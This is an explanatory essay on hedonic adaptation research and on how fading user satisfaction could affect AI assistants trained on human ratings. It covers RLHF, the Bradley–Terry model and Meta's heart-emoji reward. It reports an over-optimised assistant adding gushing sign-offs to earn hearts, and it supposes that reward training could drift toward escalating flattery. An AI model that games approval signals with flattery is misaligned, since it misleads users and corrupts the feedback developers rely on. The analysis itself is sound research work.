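# Hedonic adaptation and AI systems rewarded for human reactions

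## What hedonic adaptation is, and how human reactions become a training signal

Hedonic adaptation is the weakening of a feeling or judgment about something good or bad as exposure to it continues. In the first week, the owner of a new phone enjoys its sharp screen and fast camera. By the third month the owner barely notices them, though the phone hasn't changed. Users could adapt to an AI assistant in the same way. The first time it turns scrambled notes into a clear letter, the user is delighted and may press the thumbs-up button. By the fiftieth letter, the user copies the text and closes the window without rating it.

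Fading satisfaction is a commercial problem for the phone's maker, but it may matter more for the assistant, because developers use people's reactions to train it. Training makes the outputs that people approve of more likely and the others less likely. If satisfaction with the same thing fades, a system rewarded for satisfaction might learn to offer something stronger or newer each time to earn the same approval. Or the fading might lower every output's score equally, which wouldn't change which output is best. Which of these happens depends on how people adapt and how developers collect the reactions.

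### From lifted weights to the treadmill

The idea of a moving standard began in the study of perception. The psychologist Harry Helson developed it from the 1930s onwards, at first to explain colour vision. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson’s Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces how it later spread to the rest of psychology and then to economics. Helson called the standard the adaptation level. It is formed by past experience, and a person judges new experiences against it. Whatever lies at that level feels neutral. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, illustrate this with lifted weights. A person who has mostly lifted light objects has a low adaptation level and finds a middling weight heavy. If the same person then lifts a run of heavy objects, the level rises until the middling weight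 feels light. Helson treated the level as a kind of average of everything the person had encountered before, and argued in *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964) that the theory applies well beyond perception.

Brickman and Campbell (1971), in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, applied the idea of an adaptation level to happiness. They proposed that people feel pleasure when something exceeds their adaptation level and displeasure when something falls short of it. Each experience then helps set that level. A pay rise is pleasant at first, but the level rises to match it, and a year later the same salary feels ordinary. On this account, only a constant supply of new good things could keep a person satisfied, which is why the process is compared to a treadmill. People also measure themselves against others, so a rise can disappoint if colleagues still earn more. One odd implication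 is that a low standard is an asset, and Luhmann and Intelisano quote Brickman and Campbell's conclusion that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood".

The hedonic treadmill is a much stronger claim than hedonic adaptation. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, define adaptation as a reduction in the emotional intensity of good and bad circumstances, without specifying how large the reduction is. On the treadmill view, adaptation is complete, so no improvement raises happiness permanently. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, point out that a sick beggar with no family or friends would then be as happy as a healthy billionaire with plenty of both. Much of the theory's fame comes from a 1978 study of lottery winners, which is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Later writers replaced Brickman and Campbell's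 neutral resting place with a set point, the level of well-being to which a person supposedly returns after an event. This level may differ from person to person.

Partial adaptation removes only part of an improvement's lasting effect. The difference between partial and complete adaptation is large for a system trained on human reactions, because a real improvement receives lasting approval only if adaptation is partial.

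### Habituation, contrast and rising aspirations

Suppose a user rates an assistant's answers five stars in March and rates answers of the same quality four stars in June. The drop could have several causes, and they have different remedies.

The user may have habituated, meaning that their response to a repeated stimulus has declined. If the assistant opens every reply with the same warm sentence, the user may stop responding to it even if they haven't seen anything better. The review *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard 2009 definition, which excludes declines caused by tired muscles or a dulled sense organ. The response can recover with time.

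In a contrast effect, an ordinary thing seems worse after something better, or better after something worse, and a single exposure can be enough. A user who spends an afternoon with a more capable assistant may then find the old one's answers disappointing, even if they were as appealing as ever that morning.

Or the user's aspirations may have risen. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a person who spends a pay rise on dinners at a fancy restaurant. The dinners bring less joy as they become routine, which is close to habituation. But the diner also comes to see that standard of food and service as normal, and gets irritated by restaurants that fall short of it, which didn't happen before.

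Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, simulated learning agents whose reward was a weighted sum of three parts: the reward from the task itself, that reward minus what the agent had come to expect from the action, and that reward minus a fixed aspiration level. The expectation changed with experience, while the designer set the aspiration level in advance. If the total counts as the agent's momentary happiness, agents with the two extra parts were less happy than agents rewarded only for the task. Yet they learned faster and collected more task reward in a wide range of environments, partly because falling short of the aspiration level pushed them to try new actions. They performed badly when the aspiration level was too high. The result suggests why dissatisfaction might be useful, but it is little evidence of how people feel, because "happiness" here is just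 a number the model defines.

A researcher could in principle tell these processes apart. Habituation should ease after a break, a contrast effect should reverse after exposure to something worse, and a raised aspiration would probably outlast both. But a researcher can't tell from a falling star rating alone which process caused it. Luhmann and Intelisano also take a coarser distinction from Frederick and Loewenstein that matters for ratings. The person's standard may move up, so that everything scores lower, or the person may become less sensitive, so that the difference between a good thing and a very good thing shrinks. Some psychologists use "adaptation" only for the moving standard, but the broader usage suits the study of ratings, which can fall for either reason.

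### Feelings, verdicts and wants

What fades also depends on what the researcher asks. Affective measures are reports of how people feel, such as how cheerful they were during lunch. Evaluative measures are judgments of how good something is, such as how satisfied people are with their job or how good an answer was.

In *The sad tale of the aspiration treadmill*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) recalls supposing that Californians have more pleasant lives than other Americans but also higher standards, so they feel better without being more satisfied. If so, people's satisfaction would adapt to better circumstances but their feelings would not. Kahneman's team asked large samples of women to reconstruct a day of their lives and report how they had felt in each episode. Contrary to the prediction, income, marital status and education made less difference to those feelings than to satisfaction.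 Teachers at top-rated and inferior schools, for instance, differed more in their satisfaction with the work than in how they felt while doing it. Kahneman gave up the idea. A star rating for an assistant's answer is an evaluative measure, like satisfaction, so these findings are a reason not to assume that it rises and falls with the user's mood.

Liking, the pleasure an experience gives, can also change separately from wanting, the drive to seek it again. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson (2016) describe the experiment that persuaded them of this. They depleted nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brains of rats and expected the animals to enjoy sugar less. The rats' facial reactions to sweetness stayed completely normal, so they still liked it, but they no longer wanted food and stopped seeking or eating it.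 Electrical stimulation of the same brain systems quadrupled rats' drive to eat without any sign of added pleasure. Berridge and Robinson argue that in addiction wanting grows over time, while liking need not grow and may even fall. Their work concerns drugs and food, and it would be a stretch to apply it directly to chatbots, but it does mean that a user's daily return is poor evidence that the pleasure has lasted.

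### How approval becomes a reward

Developers turn human judgments into a training signal by a fairly standard route called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the stages:

1. A language model learns to imitate good answers that people have written.
2. The model generates several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
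3. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output.
4. Developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. A penalty keeps it close to its earlier version, because an assistant under unchecked pressure may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the reward model and the tuning against it as the two critical components. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies rarely run the process only once; they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. This matters for adaptation because if they ran it only once, a later change in people's standards could not affect the assistant.

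The people who compare outputs are often annotators who follow written guidelines. But a reaction-based reward, a training signal made up of people's immediate responses to outputs, can also come from ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. Users add a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the heart, then gave that model a weight of 0.3 in training, alongside 0.7 for a helpfulness model and 0.3 for a safety model. In a live test, the resulting assistant drew 28% more hearts than one trained without the heart signal. If the usual rate held in that test, the increase was roughly one extra heart for every three or four thousand messages.

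A heart or a thumbs-up is an absolute rating, a verdict on one output against a standard held in mind. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes another version, in which people label a system's behaviour "good", "okay" or "bad". A paired comparison is a choice between two outputs seen together. The usual mathematical model of such a choice, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a hidden score r and puts the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

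P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, it gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. If the person's standard then rises and both answers lose a point, an absolute rating of either answer would fall, but the chance of picking A would still be 73%. More generally, Liu and colleagues note that shifting every score by the same amount leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the shift.

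This protection is incomplete. If the person has become less sensitive and the one-point difference shrinks to half a point, the chance of picking A drops to 62%, and the comparisons carry less information about which answer is better. If the reaction to one answer fades more than the reaction to the other, say because A relies on a familiar flourish and B on a fresh one, the preference can flip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a choice between two answers may hide how strong the preference is. A user who barely cares any more can therefore leave the same record as one who cares a great deal.

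### A ceiling on approval, or a distortion of the output

Adaptation might limit how much reward an assistant can receive from human approval. Suppose an improvement raises the assistant's average rating from 4.0 to 4.5, and users then get used to the improvement. If they adapt completely, the average returns to 4.0, and the same happens after every later improvement. If they adapt partially, it might settle at 4.2. A developer who watched only the rating would undervalue the improvement, since the assistant's answers are still better than they were. But this limit doesn't necessarily change the assistant's behaviour, because if every possible answer loses the same amount, the same answer is still rated highest.

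Hedonic adaptation might also distort what the system produces to win approval. If users tire of a plain, accurate answer faster than of a flattering or surprising one, the reward starts to favour flattery and surprise. Repeated training could then produce escalation, a rise over time in the strength of some appealing feature of the system's outputs. This would be a form of Brickman and Campbell's treadmill in which the system supplies the novelty.

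Distortion can also occur without hedonic adaptation. When Meta's researchers trained an assistant too heavily to earn heart reactions, it began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly. A reward model trained on past hearts is enough to produce this habit, even if users never tire of anything. Gushing output is therefore weak evidence of a hedonic treadmill. Better evidence would be that users rate a feature lower the longer they live with it, and that later versions of the system supply more of it for that reason.

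## Do lottery winners adapt to their gain?

A lottery win is a good test of the hedonic treadmill. The gain can be large, it arrives on a known date, and chance decides who gets it, so researchers needn't worry that cheerful people earn more. If adaptation is complete, winners should end up no happier than people who never won. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) reported a result of that kind from 22 winners, and it became the best-known evidence for the treadmill. The best later studies, which had many more winners, show that winners stay more satisfied with their lives for well over a decade, although it is much less clear that they also feel better.

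### The 1978 study and its reputation

Brickman and colleagues compared 22 major winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 controls from the same areas and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) reports that the prizes averaged about $1.18 million in 2011 dollars.

Brickman and colleagues used adaptation-level theory to predict that winning a fortune would raise happiness less than people imagine, for two reasons. Ordinary pleasures, such as chatting with a friend, should immediately become less enjoyable by contrast with the thrill of winning. Through habituation, winners should also come to enjoy the new pleasures that the money buys less over time.

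On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the controls rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could easily be chance. The paralysed group averaged 2.96. Winners rated the pleasure of everyday activities at 3.33 on average and controls at 3.82, a statistically significant difference that fits the contrast prediction. The theory also implies that paralysed people should get extra enjoyment from small things, since their recent experience had been so bad, but they didn't. Their contrast effect was to idealise their past, which didn't make them happier in the present.

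People might buy lottery tickets because they take little pleasure in daily life, in which case winning would not be the cause of the winners' low scores. Brickman and colleagues ran a second study to check this, and concluded that differences between buyers and non-buyers could not explain the results. They concluded the same about the interview, which drew only some people's attention to the lottery.

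Even with these checks, the research could not show that anyone had returned to an earlier level of happiness, because the interviewers saw each winner only once, after the win. A winner who scored 4 might have been at 4 all along, risen from 4 to 5 and come back down, or started at 3 and kept the gain. Only the second case is adaptation, and a single interview can't distinguish it from the other two. The interviewers did ask people how happy they had been in the past, but memory is a poor substitute for a baseline, as the paralysed group's rosy recollections suggest. The lack of a baseline is most serious for the habituation prediction, which is entirely about change over time.

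The sample was also too small to show that winners were no happier. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the 1978 result into an effect per $100,000 won and got 0.014 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), with a standard error of 0.025. For the average prize, the plausible range runs from winners being about 0.4 standard deviations less happy than controls to 0.7 standard deviations happier, which includes effects most people would call large. Scaling the effect to the average prize assumes that each extra dollar adds the same amount of happiness, which is doubtful for million-dollar prizes, but the range would be wide on any reasonable assumption.

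Popular accounts of the study went well beyond these results. Gilbert (2004), in *The surprising science of happiness*, a talk with more than 20 million views, told the audience that a year after the event, lottery winners and paraplegics "are equally happy with their lives". The two groups' averages were more than a point apart on a five-point scale. Ten years later, Gilbert admitted, "I misstated the facts about the 1978 study" (quoted in Collins, *How happy is a paraplegic a year after losing the use of their legs?*). Journalists drew a simpler lesson from the winners alone. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cites the 1978 study to argue that a lottery can't buy happiness. The paralysed group's average was, surprisingly, above the midpoint of the scale, but it was also nearly a point below the controls' average, so it is hardly evidence that people adapt completely.

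### Following winners from year to year

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people every year. Some will happen to win a lottery between interviews, and their earlier answers supply the missing baseline. But few people in an ordinary panel win much.

In *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, Gardner and Oswald (2006) identified 137 lottery wins of £1,000 or more in the British Household Panel Survey. The largest was about £117,000 and the median was just under £2,000. They measured mental strain with the General Health Questionnaire, which has twelve questions on topics such as sleep, worry and concentration and is scored from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning more strain. They compared these winners with people who had won nothing and people who had won less than £1,000.

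In the year of the win, the larger winners' strain rose by about half a point more than the other groups', though with so few winners this could be noise. A year later, their strain was slightly lower than before the win. Two years after the win, their score was 1.22 points lower than two years before it, while the other groups' scores had risen by nearly 0.2, a relative improvement of about 1.4 points. For comparison, Gardner and Oswald estimate that being widowed immediately worsens the score by about 5 points.

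This is close to the reverse of a hedonic treadmill, where pleasure comes early and then fades. Gardner and Oswald suggest that winners may save the money at first and benefit only when they spend it, or that a win may be disruptive at first. They stopped at two years, so they don't claim to have tested long-run adaptation. Their questionnaire might also be poor at detecting a lasting gain because it asks people to compare themselves with how they usually are, and someone who has felt better for five years could truthfully report feeling the same as usual.

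The German evidence is harder to interpret. Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Delay and Deservingness after Winning the Lottery*, a 2008 working paper, concluded that winners take almost three years to enjoy their money, perhaps because they first have to feel that they deserve it. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Oswald & Winkelmann (2008)* gives the underlying figures, which compare winners of at least €3,633 with smaller winners on an eleven-step scale of life satisfaction. Relative to the year before the win, the larger winners were 0.24 points lower after about six months, 0.28 lower after eighteen months, and 0.20 higher in the third year. The database marks these changes as not statistically significant.

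Eleven years later, the same two economists, Oswald and Winkelmann, studied a larger sample of winners. Money magazine reports that it included 342 people who had won at least about $2,770. Their chapter, *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, found that wins, especially big ones, raise people's satisfaction with their income and their lives. According to *Oswald and Winkelmann (2019) on Lottery Wins and Happiness* (2020), a blog outline of the chapter, a sizeable win initially raises satisfaction with income by as much as a 20% pay rise would, and the effect fades within a couple of years. Life satisfaction follows the same course on a smaller scale. In the first German analysis the benefit arrives in about the third year, but in the second it has mostly gone by then. Both can't be right about the typical winner, and samples of a few hundred modest wins are probably too noisy to settle the question.

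Lindqvist and colleagues put the earlier studies on a common scale, including three with little or no baseline problem but imprecise estimates. Kuhn and colleagues studied the Dutch Postcode Lottery six months after the draw and found no significant effect on happiness. Apouey and Clark added more years of British data to Gardner and Oswald's analysis and found gains two years after a win but not one year after. Lindahl studied Swedish winners over a longer period. The effects below are in standard deviations per $100,000 won, and positive numbers mean winners did better.

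| Study | Winners | Average prize | Time since win | Measure | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brickman and colleagues, US | 22 | $1,182,000 | not given | Happiness | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Lindahl, Sweden | 626 | $5,600 | 0–12 years | Mental health | 0.280 | 0.124 |
| Gardner and Oswald, UK | 137 | $8,800 | 2 years | Mental health | 2.952 | 1.048 |
| Kuhn and colleagues, Netherlands | 223 | $22,500 | 6 months | Happiness | −0.112 | 0.216 |
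| Apouey and Clark, UK | 674 | $5,800 | 2 years | Life satisfaction | 1.369 | 0.424 |
| Lindqvist and colleagues, Sweden | 2,589 | $106,000 | 5–22 years | Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.014 |

Gardner and Oswald's British estimate of the effect on mental health is more than 200 times the one that Lindqvist and colleagues later found for the same outcome. Part of the reason may be that the first few thousand pounds help more than the next hundred thousand, but Lindqvist and colleagues doubt that this could explain so large a gap.

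Lindqvist and colleagues think the main problem is low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. In a noisy study, an estimate has to be far from zero to count as significant, so if the true effect is small, any significant result exaggerates it. They calculate that if the true effect on mental health were 0.044, the top of their own plausible range, Lindahl's study would have had a 6.5% chance of a significant result. Such a result would have overstated the effect nearly sevenfold on average, and 16% of the time it would have been in the wrong direction. The two British studies were noisier still. Effects may be much larger soon after a win than a decade later, but even with an early effect of 0.31, the largest the Dutch data allow, the British studies would have had only a 6% and an 11% chance of detecting it.

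I take this to be a strong reason to set aside the small panels' findings about timing, whether of delay or of fading.

### The Swedish study

Lindqvist and colleagues found so many large winners because they started from lottery records instead of a general survey. They used three lotteries. In one, a monthly subscription lottery, they matched each large winner with four non-winners of the same sex and year of birth who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. The other two were part of a scratch-card game in which winning players appear on television, where another draw determines their prize. Some receive a lump sum and others a monthly payment for 10 to 50 years. Within each group the researchers compared, only luck determined who won a large prize, a small one or nothing.

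In 2016 Statistics Sweden sent these people a questionnaire about their well-being. The covering letter didn't mention lotteries, to avoid reminding people of their win. The researchers received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69%, and found no sign that winning affected who replied. They had published their analysis plan before seeing any of the data, which limited their freedom to choose analyses that gave the result they wanted.

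Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. The effect is small, though Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that it matches the benefit of cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute. It is also about as large as one would expect from comparing richer and poorer Swedes, if the prize is treated as a yearly income spread over 20 years. Satisfaction with personal finances rose more, by 0.067 standard deviations, and seems to account for most of the rise in life satisfaction.

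The effect on life satisfaction showed no sign of fading. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, if anything larger than the overall figure. The year of a win isn't random, so early winners may differ from later ones in ways that affect this comparison. Still, Lindqvist and colleagues found a clear effect after at least 11 years, which they would not have found if winners had returned completely to their earlier level of satisfaction.

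Winners' satisfaction with their finances declined with time since the win. This could be adaptation, as winners come to see a comfortable bank balance as normal. But their wealth also shrinks as they spend the prize. They spend it slowly, contrary to folklore, and researchers can still detect the extra wealth well over a decade later. A winner who is less pleased with a smaller sum hasn't necessarily adapted. The life satisfaction result is more impressive because it held up while the money was shrinking.

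The main gap in the evidence is the first few years after a win, because nobody in the Swedish sample had won less than five years before the survey. Suppose that $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations in the first year, and that the effect then fell to 0.037 by the fifth year and stayed there. Winners would have lost three-quarters of their gain to adaptation, but the survey would have produced the same results. Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that their design is unsuited to studying short-run adaptation, though they can reject complete adaptation of life satisfaction. The Dutch study did measure people after six months, but its estimate is so imprecise that it fits either a large early boost or none.

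A prize also makes the winner richer than the neighbours. If people judge their income partly against other people's, some of the lasting satisfaction may come from the winner's improved standing, and wouldn't occur if everyone received the same sum. Lindqvist and colleagues also cite studies of another kind of windfall, cash grants in poorer countries, which improved well-being in Kenya and Malawi but not in Ecuador. Those gains were short-run, so they don't show how long the benefit lasts.

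### Lasting satisfaction without a clear gain in feeling

The Swedish winners' feelings improved less than their life satisfaction. The effect of $100,000 was 0.016 standard deviations on happiness and 0.013 on mental health. Neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, and both were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the happiness question ("All things considered, how happy would you say that you are?") also calls for an overall judgment, and people's answers to it are closely correlated with their life satisfaction. The mental health score, which comes from the same twelve-item questionnaire that Gardner and Oswald used, is a purer measure of feeling. In an interview for Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, the research team said that happiness researchers often treat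 life satisfaction and happiness as interchangeable.

The gap between happiness and life satisfaction might be narrower than in these averages. The estimated effect on happiness among the earliest winners was 0.038, just short of statistical significance, and the gap shrinks when the researchers leave out the very largest prizes. I put moderate weight on the gap and more on the finding that life satisfaction stays up.

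If the gap is real, it could have arisen in at least two ways. Winners may have felt much better at first and then adapted, while their judgment of their lives held steady. Or the money may never have improved their feelings much. A survey that begins in year five can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is plausible because a question about life as a whole prompts winners to consider the money, but they probably aren't thinking about it while stuck in traffic or eating lunch. Kahneman's findings on income and daily feelings are consistent with this.

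The 1978 study may have been roughly right about happiness, despite its weak design. Brickman and colleagues asked about happiness, and their estimate of 0.014 per $100,000 is almost identical to the Swedish figure of 0.016. The mistake was to conclude that winners had gained nothing lasting, since asking about life satisfaction might have produced a different result. With only 22 winners, though, it probably wouldn't have produced a clear one. Even if the Swedish effect on life satisfaction held for prizes as large as theirs, a study of that size would have detected it only about three times in ten.

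Anyone measuring satisfaction with a product must also choose between asking people how good it is and asking how it makes them feel. A person can sincerely judge an AI assistant to be excellent long after using it has stopped being a pleasure, just as a lottery winner can be glad of the money without feeling cheerful on a given afternoon. A star rating is a judgment, and if star ratings behave like life satisfaction, a real improvement could keep them higher for years. A heart emoji is probably closer to a report of feeling, so the increase in hearts might fade sooner, even if the assistant remains as good. The analogy is limited because judging one answer is a much smaller task than judging a life. Testing it would require asking the same users both questions, starting before the improvement and continuing through the first weeks after it, a period that the lottery studies mostly missed.

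## Which life changes last: the revised set-point theory

A lottery prize may change little in a person's life besides their bank balance. Marriage, job loss and serious disability change what people do all day, so they are a harder test of the claim that everyone returns to a set point. Since the early 2000s, psychologists and economists have used panel surveys to follow people through such events. They had to revise the theory because they found that people get used to some changes within a couple of years and to others slowly or hardly at all.

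### What a test of adaptation needs

Like the 1978 lottery study, most early research on adaptation had no baseline from before the event. Luhmann and Intelisano explain that baseline data were scarce for so long because few people in any sample lose a spouse or a job in a given year, so the survey has to be large and run for many years. Much of the evidence comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has asked a representative sample about their life satisfaction every year since 1984.

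Finding that people in bad circumstances are happier than outsiders would expect is not enough to show adaptation. Diener and colleagues point out that it may only show how poorly outsiders predict other people's feelings.

Researchers also need a comparison group of people who didn't go through the event. Suppose people who marry average 7.5 out of 10 before the wedding and 7.5 again five years later, while similar people who stay unmarried slip from 7.5 to 7.2. Marriage then left the married group 0.3 points higher than they would otherwise have been, even though their scores alone would suggest complete adaptation. Yap, Anusic and Lucas found a pattern of this kind in 2012 when they matched people who married with similar people who did not. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, satisfaction was declining in both groups, as is normal at that age, and marriage kept the married group permanently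 above the other.

### What the panels found

The early German results on marriage, which Lucas and three colleagues published in 2003, had no such comparison group. Satisfaction rose around the wedding and then, on average, returned to its earlier level. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, this took only a couple of years.

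The starting point was also questionable. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack notes in *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (Replication Index, 2026) that many Germans live together for several years before they marry, so their "before" scores already include much of the benefit of having a partner. Zimmermann and Easterlin showed in 2006 that single people became happier when they moved in with someone and happier still around the wedding. The boost from the wedding then faded, but they remained as happy as when they had lived together before marrying, and happier than when they were single, so they apparently had not adapted to having a partner.

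Widowed people recovered more from their lowest point than people who had divorced or lost a job. Even so, Diener and colleagues report that recovery from widowhood took about eight years and was not quite complete.

Unemployment is the clearest counterexample to the treadmill. Schimmack reports that satisfaction stays low for as long as people are out of work and recovers when they find a new job, without a honeymoon period. If people judged their lives against the recent past, they would gradually get used to unemployment, and a new job would then lift them above people who never lost one. Early studies found that some of the loss in satisfaction remained after people returned to work, which Diener and colleagues could not explain in 2006, but that finding did not hold up in studies with better controls.

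Lucas used two national panels to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after the onset of a disability. People certified as 100% disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than they had been before, with very little recovery. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a fall of that size takes someone from the middle of the population to below nearly nine in ten people. Schimmack cautions that many of these people were older and in declining health. Their circumstances may have kept getting worse, in which case flat scores don't show that a younger person with a stable disability would fail to adapt.

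The evidence on divorce is less settled. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, a 2007 review by Lucas, lists divorce among the events with lasting effects. But in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) reported that people in German data adapted to it. Luhmann and Intelisano also conclude that people usually recover within a few years. Schimmack's explanation is that people adjust to the divorce itself but not to being without a partner. If so, average life satisfaction after divorce depends on how many people find a new partner.

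Researchers can also measure how many people's long-run satisfaction changes, regardless of which events they experience. Fujita and Diener compared Germans' average satisfaction in the first five years of a 17-year period with their average in the last five. The change was statistically significant for 24% of people, and for 9% it was about two standard deviations or more. This is far more change than a fixed set point would allow, although roughly three-quarters of people showed no clear change.

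### The five revisions

Diener and colleagues drew these results together in 2006 and proposed five changes to Brickman and Campbell's theory.

1. The set point is above neutral. In about three-quarters of the samples in one review, people reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion. Later work found most people above neutral even in groups as different as the Amish, the Maasai and the Inughuit of Greenland.
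2. People have different set points. Identical twins raised apart are much more alike in well-being than fraternal twins raised apart, and personality predicts well-being better than any single demographic fact does. Genes don't fix the level, however. Luhmann and Intelisano put the heritability of well-being at 30% to 40% on average. The often-quoted figure of 80% applies only to the part of well-being that is stable over time.
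3. One person can have several set points. In survey data, older people report less pleasant emotion than younger people, but also less unpleasant emotion and more satisfaction with work and home. Unpleasant emotion is also the steadier of the two kinds. Over eight years in an Australian panel, people's earlier and later levels of unpleasant emotion correlated at 0.48, against 0.23 for pleasant emotion.
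4. The set point can move. Besides the panel results, Diener and colleagues cite differences between countries. Nine objective characteristics, including income, life expectancy and political stability, account for 85% of the variation in national well-being. If people adapted completely to their conditions, only recent changes in those conditions should matter. This evidence is weaker than the panels, because people in different countries may also use the answer scale differently.
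5. People differ in how far they adapt to the same event. The average return to baseline after marriage combined people who stayed happier for years with people whose satisfaction fell and stayed down. The spread in these changes was almost as large as the spread in people's starting levels. Less satisfied people gained more from marriage in the long run, possibly because they had less support beforehand. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise on their own.

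The differences between people matter to anyone who relies on an average. After an update, an AI assistant's average rating could return to its old level because every user got used to the improvement, or because half the users still love the new version and the other half have come to dislike it. A developer who trained on the average reaction would treat these two situations as the same.

### Stronger effects on judgments than on feelings

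Diener and colleagues left open whether judgments such as life satisfaction adapt more slowly than moods and emotions. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) compared the two in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, a meta-analysis that pooled longitudinal data on 65,911 people from 188 publications. They separated affective well-being (moods and emotions) from cognitive well-being (evaluative measures such as life satisfaction). The data covered four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) and four work events, including unemployment and re-employment.

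For most events, Luhmann and colleagues found that the effects on cognitive well-being were stronger and more consistent across samples than those on affective well-being. After childbirth, feelings and judgments changed in opposite directions. These results fit those for the Swedish lottery winners, whose life satisfaction rose more than their happiness. They don't quite show how quickly each one fades, though, because a judgment can react more strongly than a mood and still fade just as fast.

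Luhmann and colleagues also found in their meta-analysis that the differences between events did not depend on how desirable the events are supposed to be, which casts doubt on the common idea that people get used to good things and never to bad ones. Many of the best-documented lasting effects follow losses, but Luhmann and Intelisano cite studies in which people stayed more satisfied after cosmetic surgery or a move to a greener neighbourhood.

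### A better house for families in slums

Researchers can't randomly assign people to marry or lose their jobs, but a charity with too few houses can allocate them by lottery. TECHO, which works in Latin American slums, provides one-room prefabricated houses of 18 square metres. They have no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing, but they replace dirt-floored shacks made of cardboard, tin and plastic. In *The Half-Life of Happiness*, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) used TECHO's lotteries in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay to study 2,373 households in 74 settlements. TECHO offered a house to 57% of them, and more than 85% of those households accepted. Those who didn't accept could not afford their 10% share of the cost, about $100.

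TECHO built the houses in two rounds, but in each country the interviewers returned to all the settlements at the same time. By then, first-round families had been in their houses for 24 months on average and second-round families for 16. Interviewers asked how satisfied people were with their floor, walls, roof and protection from rain, and with the quality of their lives.

At 16 months, the share of people satisfied with each feature of the house was between 54% and 97% higher than among families who had not been offered one. The share satisfied with their quality of life was about 40% higher. In the settlements with eight more months of exposure, the effect on quality of life was 60% smaller and the effects on satisfaction with the house were 41% to 55% smaller, though all were still above zero. This trial is good evidence that people adapt, at least in part, to improvements in basic needs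 such as shelter, which some psychologists had suggested they don't.

Galiani and colleagues checked several other explanations. The earlier families' houses were in no worse repair, and their income and assets had not fallen relative to other families'. Better-off and worse-off families adapted at the same pace, which counts against the idea that the pleasure came from outranking the neighbours.

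The evidence for fading is still weaker than the evidence for the initial gain. The lottery decided which families got a house, but TECHO built first in the settlements where its volunteers finished their census early. The two sets of settlements looked alike at the outset, but no family answered at both 16 and 24 months, so the fade comes from comparing different settlements. Galiani and colleagues also registered the trial only in 2017, five years after they finished collecting data, so registration could not limit their choice of analyses.

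In the final, 2018 version of the study, Galiani and colleagues extrapolate from a model to forecast that the whole gain disappears after 28 months. A simpler curve, on which families lose about 11% of the remaining gain each month, also produces a 60% drop in eight months, but it leaves a quarter of the 16-month gain in place at month 28. A curve that levels off would fit too, so two points in time aren't enough to show where the decline ends.

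In this trial, the effects on satisfaction with housing and satisfaction with life both shrank by roughly half, and neither had disappeared by the last interviews. Schimmack therefore overstates the contrast when he cites the trial as a case in which housing satisfaction lasted while life satisfaction "faded completely". A German study by Nakazato and Schimmack shows the contrast more clearly. They followed people from five years before a house move to five years after it. Satisfaction with housing rose with the move and stayed above its starting level, but life satisfaction barely changed throughout. Schimmack's explanation is that people asked about life as a whole think of work, health and relationships rather than a decent house.

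A star rating for an AI assistant's answer is more like a rating of a roof than a rating of life as a whole, because it covers one specific thing. The findings on German movers suggest that such ratings could reflect a real improvement for years. But the slum families' ratings of their roofs lost about half their gain in eight months, though the roofs were still sound, so even specific ratings are only partly protected from adaptation.

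### Feeling less or using the scale differently

A family that calls its roof "very satisfactory" in the first year and only "satisfactory" in the second may be enjoying the roof less, or it may enjoy the roof just as much but have a stricter standard for the top answer. Galiani and colleagues recognise this problem. Random assignment deals with some people being more generous raters than others, but their method assumes that receiving a house did not change how people use the scale. If it did, the change would look just like adaptation in their data.

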